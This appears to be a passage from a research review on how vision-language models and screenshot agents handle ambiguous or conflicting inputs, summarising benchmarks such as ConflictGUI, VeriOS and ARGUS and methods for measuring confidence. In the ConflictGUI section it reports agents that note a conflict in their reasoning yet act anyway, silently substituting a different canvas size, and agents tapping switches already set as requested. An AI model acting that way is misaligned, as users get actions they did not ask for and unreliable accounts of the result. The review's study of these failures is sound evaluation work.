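The JSON form had little effect on most models. For 15 of the 16, abstention recall changed by 7 percentage points or less, and it didn't always rise. The exception was LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, whose recall fell by more than half. Two of the Qwen3-VL models abstained a little more with the form but also gave fewer correct answers, so it's unclear whether the form made them more careful.

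The form had a field where a model could describe its doubts, but if the model then committed to an answer in the other field, the judges would have counted that as an answer. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that JSON makes models abstain, and it does not show whether models flag ambiguity more often when they have a separate space for reasoning.

MM-AQA tested other additions to the reply. The table shows the results for two of the models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of answerable items the model answered correctly, and the second is its abstention recall.

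| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | GPT-5, exams | GPT-5, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.7% / 1.2% | 67.3% / 17.0% | 68.3% / 4.9% | 62.9% / 2.0% |
| Reason step by step | 68.0% / 1.6% | 67.8% / 15.7% | 64.1% / 4.8% | 62.4% / 0.6% |
| Rate confidence; ratings of 1–3 count as abstaining | 57.7% / 26.6% | 66.2% / 52.8% | 62.8% / 39.0% | 61.7% / 58.6% |
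| Strong pressure to abstain if unsure | 59.7% / 41.7% | 64.6% / 71.2% | 61.8% / 37.2% | 61.2% / 53.5% |
| Assess missing evidence first, then answer or abstain | 64.3% / 62.8% | 46.4% / 82.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Second agent verifies | 38.2% / 82.9% | 46.2% / 85.2% | 53.6% / 61.7% | 55.8% / 69.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to abstention. The prompt told models to avoid unsupported assumptions and verify their conclusions, but it didn't mention that they could decline to answer.

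For the row on confidence ratings, models had to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Madhusudhan and colleagues then counted every answer with a rating of 3 or less as an abstention, even if the model had committed to it. This rule accounts for most of the apparent rise in abstention.

Abstention recall depends heavily on the cut-off. For the same exam answers from Claude, recall is 5.5% if only ratings of 1 count as abstentions and 58.9% if ratings up to 4 count. The published rates imply that the higher cut-off also counts about a third of the answerable items as abstentions. The ratings might still be useful to a reader, but a user who sees "on, confidence 3" has received an answer, and the model hasn't abstained unless some software acts on the rating.

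Asking Claude to assess the available and missing evidence before deciding whether to answer had a much larger effect. On exam items, abstention recall rose to 62.8% with no loss of accuracy compared with the plain prompt. On documents, recall was higher still, but correct answers fell from 67.3% to 46.4%. This prompt also presented abstention as an option, so the assessment of evidence may not account for the whole effect. Results for this prompt are available only for Claude.

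### Adding a second agent

In MM-AQA's two-agent set-up, one copy of the model answers the question. A second copy, the verifier, receives the evidence and the proposed answer, then either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know".

With a verifier, Claude's abstention recall on exam items rose from 1.2% to 82.9%, but its correct answers fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. GPT-5 showed smaller changes in both. Qwen's abstention on unanswerable items rose from 4.0% to 56.2%, while its correct answers fell from 50.0% to 36.0%. The published figures imply that Claude's verifier turned about half of all answerable exam items into abstentions.

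Some of those abstentions replaced wrong answers, which a user might welcome. In the one-pass version, the verifier was instructed to abstain if the proposed answer was incorrect or the evidence was insufficient, to take an adversarial role, and to treat a wrong approval as worse than an abstention. Those instructions partly explain the high rates, and a milder verifier might keep more of the correct answers.

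Madhusudhan and colleagues also let the two agents exchange feedback for up to three rounds. With GPT-5, this recovered some accuracy on documents, from 55.8% to 60.1%, but abstention recall dropped from 69.4% to 48.9%. More discussion gave the first agent more chances to produce an answer that the verifier would accept, even when the evidence supported no answer.

### Which problems models notice

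On TRAPSBench, models abstained more often when the problem was in the question than when it was in the video, by a median factor of about four. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of the false-premise questions for the seesaw, dice and similar scenes, but on only 6.5% of the videos of those scenes that stopped too early. A model can often spot a false premise from the text alone, but to spot an early ending it has to notice that the video never shows the outcome.

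The size of that gap is uncertain. It comes from what Pramono and colleagues call their original evaluation, and abstention on the visual problems is more common in the newer results behind their main scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstains on 18.8% of videos with a wall and 16.9% of cut-off videos in the newer results, compared with 11.0% and 6.5% in the original evaluation. This shrinks the model's gap from about 4.1-fold to about 2.4-fold. The direction of the difference seems reliable, but "fourfold" may be too high.

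Models may abstain more often on visual problems when the problem is obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on MM-AQA, under a prompt that combined strong pressure to abstain with step-by-step reasoning, fit this pattern fairly well. It abstained far more often on documents with missing evidence than on those with a contradictory note. On exam questions, it did best when the question made no sense for the image (78.5%), and worse when the picture was heavily blurred or darkened (43.3%) or the question had several defensible readings (45.8%). This fits the suggestion by Madhusudhan and colleagues that models abstain when a gap is obvious and otherwise try to recover an answer.

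The contradiction result holds under a different prompt that doesn't pressure Claude to abstain. If a confidence rating of 4 or less counts as an abstention, Claude abstained on 96.4% of the documents with a blurred figure but only 34.1% of those with a contradictory note.

It is less clear that degraded evidence makes models abstain less often. Claude abstained on 71.4% of the documents with corrupted numbers or tables, close to its average of 74.5% for all altered documents. This may be because the researchers also erased random words from many of those pages, which left visible gaps. A single wrong figure in an otherwise clean table would be harder to notice.

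Abstaining also may not be the best response to the contradictory note. The researchers left the original evidence in place, so a careful person might well answer from the document and mention the conflict. That reply would flag the problem well, but the scoring would count it as a failure to abstain unless it contained one of the listed phrases. The low abstention rate therefore shows that Claude usually committed to an answer, but some of those answers may have mentioned the contradiction.

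### What this implies for an "unknowns" field

None of the three experiments gave models a form with an "unknowns" field, so the evidence about such a field is indirect. A model can fill in the field and still give an answer, so one that rarely abstains might still list what is unclear.

The JSON results suggest that structure alone won't make a model more cautious. An "unknowns" field would probably help more than plain JSON, because its name implies that there may be something to report, which TRAPSBench's two fields didn't. It would probably help less than the explicit invitation to say "I don't know", which described when the model should use that answer. With only a field label, the model has to infer this, and "none" is an acceptable entry.

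The order of the fields might also matter. If the answer comes first, the model has already committed to it when it fills in "unknowns". Claude abstained far more often when the prompt made it assess missing evidence first than when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This gives some support for putting "unknowns" before the answer, although Madhusudhan and colleagues didn't test the same instructions in both orders.

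How strongly an empty field suggests that a screenshot is clear depends on which of the tested behaviours it resembles. Suppose that one screenshot in ten is ambiguous, and that the model leaves the field empty as often as GPT-5.4-mini answered VAD-R questions when it wasn't asked about the evidence. It would then leave the field empty for every clear screenshot and 88.1% of the ambiguous ones, so a screenshot with an empty field would have about a 9% chance of being ambiguous, down from 10%. If the field instead worked as well as He and Chen's direct question about whether the image was enough, that chance would be about 1.3%.

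A direct test would need matched pairs of screenshots, such as the backup page with a normal switch and with a pale one. Researchers could compare the same model under four conditions: no field, the field before the answer, the field after it, and an explicit question about whether the screenshot is sufficient. They would have to check what each entry refers to, because a model that writes "app version not shown" on every page has filled in the field without flagging the switch.

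## Tests on screenshots and software interfaces

In the experiments described so far, a person could read the model's answer before acting on it. When a VLM operates software itself, it may act on a doubtful reading of the screen before anyone sees it. If it doesn't flag the doubt, it can tap the wrong button or make an unwanted purchase.

### How a screenshot agent works

A screenshot agent is a program that uses a VLM to carry out a user's typed instructions, such as "Turn off automatic backup", on a phone or computer. The program sends the model a screenshot, the instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with one action from a fixed list, usually a tap at certain coordinates, a scroll, some text to type, or a stop. The program carries out the action and repeats the cycle with a new screenshot until the model replies with a stop.

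Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, define such agents as working only from what is visible, without access to the software's code. This makes the greyed-out backup switch harder to interpret, because the code would normally record that the control is disabled, while the screenshot shows only that it is pale.

Suppose the user asks the agent to make sure backup is on. The switch looks on, so the agent will probably stop and report success, even if a master setting has turned backup off. If the user asks the agent to turn backup off, it will probably tap a switch that may not respond. Many agents write a line of reasoning before each action and could express doubt there, but the program only carries out the action.

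### Pairing feasible and conflicting instructions

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictGUI, a benchmark that tests whether agents operating graphical user interfaces (GUIs) stop when they should. Its screenshots, instructions and correct actions come from three existing collections of Android tasks. Two VLMs rewrote the instructions so that each contained exactly one conflict. Each conflicting instruction is therefore paired with a feasible one for the same screenshot. The agent should take the original action when given the feasible instruction, and stop and report failure when given the conflicting one.

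Some of the conflicts are within the instruction itself, as in "Click the BBC News icon to send an email", so an agent could detect them without looking at the screen. Other instructions make sense on their own but conflict with the screenshot, such as a request for a red app icon when the icon is blue, for the second product when the page shows only one, or for an item under $500 when the only item costs $842.03.

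Two annotators checked that each conflict was real and that stopping was the right response. They accepted 86.9% of the screen conflicts without changes and revised or replaced most of the rest. A third annotator then sampled 100 conflicts of each type and passed 98 of the screen conflicts and 95 of the internal conflicts, in which the instruction contradicts itself. The test set has 1,800 feasible instructions, another 822 with an internal conflict, and another 874 that conflict with the screen.

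Across the ten models tested, success averaged 74% on feasible instructions, 9% on internal conflicts and 5% on screen conflicts. The table shows six of these models. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary prompt and the second is for one that also told the model to check whether the instruction was feasible.

| Model | Feasible | Internal conflict | Screen conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
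| GPT-5 | 76.2% / 76.2% | 4.4% / 50.6% | 1.1% / 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% / 67.2% | 31.5% / 58.5% | 11.5% / 42.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 74.2% / 77.7% | 14.2% / 29.7% | 4.4% / 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% / 76.6% | 9.4% / 47.0% | 7.4% / 36.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% / 77.2% | 5.2% / 23.8% | 5.0% / 23.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% / 84.2% | 0.2% / 0.9% | 0.2% / 0.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 stopped correctly on 10 of the 874 screen conflicts (1.14%). AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained specifically to operate phones, was the best of the ten at feasible tasks and the worst at both kinds of conflict. An agent's skill at operating an interface therefore doesn't predict whether it will stop when it should.

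Claude's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of items out of 874, so its results probably come from a different number of items. Small differences between Claude and GPT-5 are therefore unreliable, but the mismatch can't explain why both did so badly with the ordinary prompt.

### What counts as a failure

Some failures on ConflictGUI would have been harmless. If a user asks for the red Aqua Mail icon and the only Aqua Mail icon is blue, a helpful assistant might open it and mention the colour. Going ahead with the $842.03 item could cost the user money. The benchmark requires the model to stop in both cases, and its overall rates don't separate them.

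Some failures may also have been reasonable attempts to find out more. On 74.37% of the screen conflicts, GPT-5 took the same type of action that the feasible instruction required, such as a click. On about a quarter, it neither took that type of action nor stopped correctly. For example, if an instruction mentions a second product and the screen shows only one, scrolling down to look for the other is sensible but would still count as a failure.

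The scoring also gives little credit for flagging. If a model replied in text instead of acting, Huang and colleagues counted the reply as a stop if it contained a phrase such as "cannot find" or "not visible". But a model that pointed out the conflict in its reasoning and then clicked anyway got no credit. This is the right rule for judging actions, since the click happens regardless. But it means the 5% average measures abstention, and the models may have noticed more conflicts than they stopped for.

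### Acting without checking, and acting anyway

Huang and colleagues read the agents' outputs and describe two patterns of failure. In the first, which they call premise-blind execution, the agent never checks whether the instruction makes sense. One instruction was to click a calculator's AC button to save the results, although AC clears the input. A small Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted to save the conversion and that the button was visible, so it clicked the button. In another case, a dialog box covered the page, and the agent clicked the option underneath as if the box weren't there.

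In the other pattern, awareness-action mismatch, the agent mentions the conflict but acts anyway. A user of a drawing app asked for a square canvas of 1024 × 1024 pixels, but the only square option was 1920 × 1920. The agent noted in its reasoning that no option had the requested size, then selected the square one as the closest match. A user who saw only the finished canvas might not have noticed the problem.

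The two patterns need different remedies. An agent that never checks might improve if told to, but one that has already noticed the conflict needs to respond to it differently. Huang and colleagues give examples of both patterns but don't count them, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the low scores.

The canvas example also shows that a conflict may only appear partway through a task. In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 50 tasks that seemed possible at first but turned out to be impossible after several steps. The model handled 2% of them correctly, and 12% when told to check feasibility. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an instruction given at the start of a task may have less effect by the time the problem appears.

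### Telling the agent to check first

The added instruction in the table told models to verify that the request was "logically sound and consistent with the visual evidence", and to stop if the request contradicted itself or the target didn't match. On screen conflicts, this raised GPT-5's rate of correct stops from 1.14% to 48.40%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 11.50% to 42.16%. GPT-5's success on feasible tasks didn't change, and Claude's fell by about 2.5 percentage points, so neither model was just stopping more often on every task.

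This resembles the jump on photographs when He and Chen asked models directly whether the image was sufficient. In both experiments, the models could sometimes recognise the problem but rarely did so unprompted. The ConflictGUI prompt is a generous hint, though, because it describes the kinds of conflict in the test and tells the model how to respond. A user who doesn't know what might be wrong with a screen couldn't give such a precise warning. Even with the hint, GPT-5 failed on just over half of the screen conflicts.

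For five open-weight models, Huang and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt. The model had to identify the user's goal, check it against the screenshot, and then decide whether to act. The average rate of correct stops on screen conflicts was 34%, compared with 27% for the simpler instruction and 7% for neither. But the structured prompt did slightly worse than the simpler one on Qwen3-VL-8B, and it cost UI-TARS-1.5-7B nearly 6 points on feasible tasks. (The researchers got higher rates by also steering the models' internal activations.)

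Some of the conflicts may be detectable from the wording of the instruction alone. Huang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that saw only the instruction. With these classifiers, the rate of correct stops on screen conflicts was 22.33%, against 13.16% for Qwen3-VL-8B alone. Detecting a screen conflict is supposed to require the screenshot, so this suggests that the rewriting left traces in the text, perhaps because people rarely specify an icon's colour when they already know its name. A model's score could therefore partly reflect sensitivity to odd phrasing.

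### Refusing to point at something that isn't there

Grounding is a narrower task: given a screenshot and a description, the model must give the coordinates of the matching element. Some grounding benchmarks include descriptions that match nothing in the screenshot, and the correct response to those is to refuse.

Xie and colleagues' OSWorld-G has 54 such items among its 564. One asks the model to open Firefox when there is no Firefox icon on the screen. Of the models they tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro regularly refused. The researchers' own models rarely did, even after training on over 2.6 million refusal examples, which were made by matching instructions with unrelated screenshots. A random mismatch is usually obvious, so the training may have taught the models little about a screen that looks right but lacks one icon.

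*VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes 900 harder refusal items among its 6,166, written by changing a detail in a valid description, such as an element's type, text, position or appearance. The prompt included an instruction to output the coordinates [-1,-1] if the task was infeasible. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly refused 78.11% of these items, GPT-4o 43.00% and Claude Sonnet 4 30.33%. Of 18 models specialised for interfaces, 13 scored zero.

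Zhou and colleagues attribute the zeros to overfitting, in which the specialised models have learned to give a location whatever the instruction. This is plausible because their training rewards accurate clicks. But the scoring accepted refusals only in the prescribed format, so a model that replied "there is no such icon" could also have been marked wrong. A score of zero shows that a model didn't refuse in the required way, but it is weaker evidence that the model couldn't tell the element was missing.

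Two groups ran the same models on these items and got very different results, which shows how much the set-up matters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.78% in Zhou and colleagues' test and 19.24% in Huang and colleagues', while UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 0.22% in the first and 26.81% in the second. Which model appears more careful therefore depends on the test. The groups probably differed in how they prompted the models and which replies they accepted.

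A benchmark's overall score can hide a model's failure to refuse. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 80.1% on VenusBench-GD for its 27-billion-parameter model, up 5.1 points from an earlier version. Refusal items make up only 15% of the benchmark, so a model that located everything else perfectly could score 85% without ever refusing.

### Asking the user

When an agent stops, the user has to work out what to do next. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets agents ask the user a question instead and continue after the reply. This is closer to flagging ambiguity, because an agent has to say what is unclear to ask a useful question.

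Their benchmark has 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. In about 60% of them, the agent should ask. In some, the screen is abnormal, for example because of a pop-up, a lost connection or a crash. In others, the next action is sensitive, such as sharing the user's location. The instruction may also leave out necessary information, or the screen may offer several options when the user hasn't said which they want.

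Existing models had to classify each test screenshot as normal or as one of these four kinds of problem. Their accuracy ranged from 46.52% to 60.96%. Judging from the published percentages, the test set had 187 screenshots, of which 82 were normal. A model that labeled every screenshot normal would have scored about 44%, only slightly below the weakest model tested.

Training helped considerably. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to identify the situation, ask a question if needed, and use the reply to choose an action. It classified 80.21% of the screenshots correctly. On abnormal screens, it took the right action 77.27% of the time, up from 0% before training. Its success on normal screens also rose, from 37.80% to 47.56%, so the gains on abnormal screens didn't come from giving up on ordinary tasks. The samples were small, with only about 22 abnormal screens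 in the test set.

The success rates are harder to interpret as evidence that an agent noticed a problem, because they measure whether it took the right action. An agent can close a pop-up correctly without recognising it as a reason to ask. When the user had several options to choose from, none of the 13 existing agents succeeded more than 24% of the time. An agent needs to ask in these cases because it can't infer a preference that nobody has stated.

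VeriOS is the only one of these benchmarks in which the uncertainty often comes from what is on the screen. However, designers make crash messages and pop-ups easy to notice, but grey out a switch to make it less noticeable.

### Ordinary switches

The phone-switch benchmark in *See, Think, Act* is the closest to the backup example. For each switch, Wu and colleagues wrote one instruction to turn it on and another to turn it off. One of the two is always already satisfied, and the right response to it is to leave the switch alone and report that the task is complete.

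Agents often chose to tap these switches anyway, which would have reversed the setting if the tap landed in the right spot. OS-Atlas-7B did so in 64.10% of such cases, UI-TARS-7B in 48.29%, and the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B in 20.67%. A prompt that told the agent to compare the current state with the requested one cut UI-TARS-7B's rate to 27.54% but left AgentCPM-GUI's at about 30%. Training four agents on the same comparison brought all their rates below 4%.

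So the agents could learn to read clear switches, or at least to match their labels. After training, their choice between tapping a switch and leaving it alone agreed with the labels about 96% of the time. About 9% of the labels are wrong, so an agent that read every switch perfectly would have agreed with only about 91% of them. The trained agents must have reproduced some of the mistakes made by the two VLMs that labelled the data.

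This data probably also contains few switches whose state is unclear, because the filter removed any switch on which the two VLMs disagreed. If both labelled a pale switch "on", it stayed in the data as an ordinary "on" switch, and training on it would teach an agent to ignore the paleness. *HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortage in the recorded tasks used to train agents, where few actions depend on subtle visual or contextual cues.

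### How far the results apply to the greyed-out switch

ConflictGUI changes the instruction but not the screenshot. When the instruction mentions a red icon, the agent can tell from the word "red" which feature to check. "Turn off automatic backup" contains no such clue that the switch is pale. The agent has to notice this unprompted and know what greyed-out controls usually mean. In this respect, the switch should be harder than most of ConflictGUI's items.

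In other respects, listing unknowns may be easier than stopping, because the model can still give its answer, whereas a stop action abandons the task. Developers also train and prompt agents to complete tasks, which probably makes them less likely to stop than a chat model would be to mention a doubt about a screenshot. GPT-5's 1.14% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would list the pale switch as an unknown, and the true rate could be much higher.

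The correct response is also less clear-cut. When an instruction conflicts with the screen, ConflictGUI treats stopping as right and acting as wrong. But tapping the greyed-out switch once might be a good way to find out whether it's locked, provided that the agent reports the result. For a riskier control, such as a greyed-out "Delete account" button, asking first would be better. A fair test would have to score the report as well as the action.

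The awareness-action mismatch probably carries over, because it doesn't depend on where the doubt comes from. If an agent can write that no canvas has the requested size and then choose one anyway, a model could also describe the switch as faded and still return an empty list of unknowns. Any description the model gives of the screen is therefore worth reading alongside the list.

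## Measurements of confidence: stated numbers, probabilities and repeated answers

Some agents note a problem in their reasoning and then act anyway, but many replies contain no such note. Researchers have therefore looked for doubt in the confidence number a model states on request, the probabilities it assigns to its words, and how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. Each measure gives every answer a score, which software could use to warn a user or stop an agent from clicking.

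Most tests of these scores check how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, not clear images from ambiguous ones.

### How to get a score

Researchers can get a stated confidence by prompting the model for a percentage along with its answer, then using software to extract the number from the reply. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. But "95%", like "no unknowns", may just be a common way to end that kind of reply.

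A model computes token probabilities before it chooses each token of its reply. Suppose it assigns 70% to "on" and 30% to "off" when answering the backup question. The reply contains only "on", but software with access to the probabilities can record the 70%. For longer answers, the software can compute the entropy at each token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and then take the average or the highest value.

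These figures depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them, and at 0.1 a 70/30 split becomes about 99.98/0.02, which hides nearly all the doubt. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, measured this effect on 12 open-weight models. On short answers, the highest token entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 at temperature 0.1 and 0.75 at temperature 1.

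They also tested P(true), a mix of the first two signals, stated numbers and probabilities. The model is shown its own answer and must choose between "True" and "False". Its confidence is measured as the probability it assigns to "True", rather than a number it states.

Agreement needs no access to probabilities. Software asks the same question several times, at a temperature that allows some variation, and counts how many answers match the first. For free-form answers it has to decide what counts as a match, since "on" and "enabled" mean the same thing here. Semantic entropy handles this by first grouping answers with the same meaning, usually with a second model that judges whether each answer implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

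H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the groups and measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to turn a model's output into a set or region with a chosen error rate. For the backup question, software could choose a probability cut-off that keeps the right answer in 90% of the known examples, then keep every answer above that cut-off. If the cut-off is 20%, a 70/30 split leaves both "on" and "off" in the set, which comes close to flagging the switch as ambiguous.

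But the 90% is an average over all cases. If one screenshot in ten is ambiguous, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of the clear screenshots and only 45% of the ambiguous ones, and still reach 90% overall. The error rate also may not hold if the new screenshots don't resemble the known examples.

### Stated numbers

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,500 questions in which models name what a picture shows, such as a bird species, a landmark or a phone model. The team works at Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. To test stated confidence, they asked five models for a best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

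The table shows calibration error (ECE) and slope, which is roughly how many points accuracy rises for each extra point of confidence. The ideal slope is 1. Accuracy and the share of questions declined come from a separate run that didn't ask for confidence. Those two figures leave out pictures of people.

| Model | Accuracy | Declined to answer | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 37.9% | 0.550 |
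| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 44.0% | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 42.3% | 0.396 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | Not reported | Not reported | 64.8% | 0.261 |

All five models were heavily overconfident. Gemini stated at least 95% confidence on more than 85% of the questions, though it got fewer than half right. Only GPT-5.1 often stated low confidence.

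The benchmark's design probably makes the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary pictures. Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that five leading models all answered correctly, and removed some of the other easy ones. A model that says 90% for each of 100 pictures and gets 90 right is well calibrated. If the researchers remove 60 pictures that it got right, it has 30 right out of 40, or 75%, and looks overconfident although its answers and stated confidence are the same. Selection alone would explain a gap as large as Gemini's only if they had removed roughly nine pictures in ten. The marking was also strict enough to count "dog" as wrong for a Bichon Frise, so a model could be justifiably sure of an answer that was marked wrong.

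WorldVQA has little bearing on ambiguity because Zhou and colleagues removed pictures that could reasonably show something else. A person who didn't know the intended answer tried each question, and Gemini 3 Pro checked each picture. When a model names the wrong bird, an expert would know the right one, but even an expert looking at the greyed-out switch would have to open another page.

Stated numbers did badly on more ordinary questions too. In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, which covered five benchmarks of questions about images, 80.7% of the readable figures were the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. Another 9.6% of replies had no readable figure. The average AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for P(true) on the same models. The models' probabilities therefore carried information about their errors that the written numbers mostly lost. (P(true) also improved with model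 size, while stated numbers stayed unreliable.)

### Ten identical answers

Asking again can also fail because a model may repeat one answer even when another would be reasonable. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a bag that a model calls a pouch. Suppose the model answers ten times and says "pouch" every time. All ten answers fall into one group, with p = 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. By this measure the model is completely certain, although the picture could reasonably show a bag.

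Now suppose someone adds a little noise to the picture before each attempt, and the answers are "pouch" five times, "bag" three times and "pocket" twice. (The counts are invented.) The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats,

close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups.

The first ten answers agree because the image encoder normally turns the same picture into the same lists of numbers each time, and chance plays a part only later, when the software picks tokens. If the encoded picture leads the model to give "pouch" a 99% probability, ten attempts will all produce "pouch" about 90% of the time. Asking again repeats the random choice of tokens but normally adds no new information about the picture. Changing the pixels slightly gives the encoder a new input, which may change the answer if one reading was only slightly ahead of another.

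To test this explanation, Ta and colleagues used VILP, a benchmark whose harder images contradict the answer that the question's wording suggests. They kept the images that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong and estimated how definite its encoding of each one was. They converted the model's internal representation of each part of the image into probabilities over words and averaged their entropy. They then compared the most definite fifth with the least definite fifth.

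Repetition alone gave high semantic entropy only for images with indefinite encodings. Adding noise also raised entropy for those with definite encodings, but by much less than in the bag example. Across two models and two benchmarks, the average increases ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, and one of the four could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

Their own score, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), adds noise and also accounts for how far apart the answers are in meaning. They pick one typical answer from each group, multiply the shares of each pair of groups by the distance between their typical answers, and add up the results, so VSE isn't an entropy despite its name. With the 5/3/2 split, the score is 0.62 if every distance is 1, but only 0.12 if every distance is 0.2. It is therefore lower for "pouch" and "bag" than for two answers with unrelated meanings.

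Ta and colleagues ran VSE on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need everyday knowledge, VSE predicted wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.80 and outperformed all 12 alternatives on every model. Its advantage over plain semantic entropy varied widely on the harder benchmarks. On VILP, switching from semantic entropy to VSE raised the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma 3. Stated confidence was close to chance on VILP for both models, at 0.52 and 0.50.

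These tests all scored VSE on predicting errors, not on detecting ambiguity, because the researchers had no labels for which images people found ambiguous. A model can make an error on a clear VILP image because the question biases it towards the usual answer.

Adding noise to the image may help partly because uncertain answers tend to change when anything in the input changes. With Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, the AUROC was 0.711 without noise and 0.783 with noise over the whole image. Noise only on the objects mentioned in the question or answers gave 0.791, which fits the idea that doubt about those objects matters. But noise everywhere except on those objects still gave 0.752, more than half of the full improvement.

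Seifi and colleagues also found that changing the inputs gave no consistent improvement over asking again with the same inputs. This suggests that the benefit of noise depends on the models and benchmarks. It doesn't refute Ta and colleagues' results, because Seifi and colleagues tested two related methods but not VSE.

VSE might well miss the greyed-out switch. The two readings of the bag depend on how it looks, so a small change to the image can change which one the model gives. But the switch looks the same under both explanations for its paleness, and its knob is on the right in every noisy copy. If the model reads a pale switch as simply "on", it will probably do so in all ten copies.

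### Rewording the question

Some methods vary the question instead of the picture, or vary both. Given the same screenshot, a model might answer "yes" to "Is automatic backup on?" and "no" to "Does the phone back itself up automatically?" The method would then count the disagreement as uncertainty about the screenshot, even though the change in wording caused it.

Ta and colleagues tested whether a model's answers vary more with the wording of a question or with its picture. They combined several rewordings of each question with several noisy copies of its picture, then grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54.3% of a group's answers came from the same rewording, and 38.8% came from the same copy of the picture. This suggests that the picture was not the main source of variation. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the gap was small for Gemma 3 (37.4%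 against 34.6%).

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose to change the inputs. They deliberately kept the noise faint, and in a separate model's representation of the inputs, rewording moved an item more than four times as far as noise did. Stronger noise would probably have narrowed the gap, but it could have destroyed the details in question. When they varied the strength on A-OKVQA, the faintest noise they tried worked best.

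### Clicks on screenshots

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for scoring a model's confidence on grounding tasks, in which the model clicks a described control. Its benchmark, ARGUS, applies 27 methods to four open-weight models on four datasets, for a total of 16 settings. The paper also tests eight of the methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have since released newer models.

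In each setting, they ranked the methods by how well each separated wrong clicks from right ones. They compared these rankings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Across the 120 pairs of open settings, the average correlation was 0.705. It was higher when only the dataset changed (0.79) than when only the model changed (0.69). A developer who finds a good method for one open model can therefore expect that method to do fairly well on new kinds of screenshot.

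The average correlation between open and closed models was 0.08. This isn't directly comparable with the figure among open models, which uses all 27 methods, because only eight of them work on closed models. But with those eight methods, the correlation among open models was still 0.616 on the same datasets, so using fewer methods explains little of the drop.

The 0.08 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.37. It averages 12 comparisons, ranging from −0.76 to 0.88, between one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the three closed ones. The closed settings' rankings also barely matched one another, with an average agreement of 0.127, so each model seems to need its own test.

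The next table shows why. Each cell gives the AUROC for stated confidence, then the AUROC for agreement, which Kumar and colleagues measured as the share of five repeated clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the original.

| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.556 / 0.798 | 0.524 / 0.508 | 0.966 / 0.596 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.711 / 0.735 | 0.695 / 0.731 | 0.817 / 0.732 |
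| OSWorld-G | 0.703 / 0.619 | 0.478 / 0.616 | 0.880 / 0.659 |
| UI-Vision | 0.723 / 0.715 | 0.516 / 0.651 | 0.636 / 0.791 |

On ScreenSpot-V2, agreement was the best of the eight methods for GPT-5.4, and stated confidence was close to useless. The reverse was true for Gemini.

Agreement between repeated answers works as a measure of confidence if a model's wrong clicks scatter more than its right ones. It fails if the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might when shrinking the screenshot has erased a small label. Stated confidence works if the model has learned, perhaps in training, to give lower numbers on the tasks it tends to fail. A model can meet one of these conditions without the other, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which.

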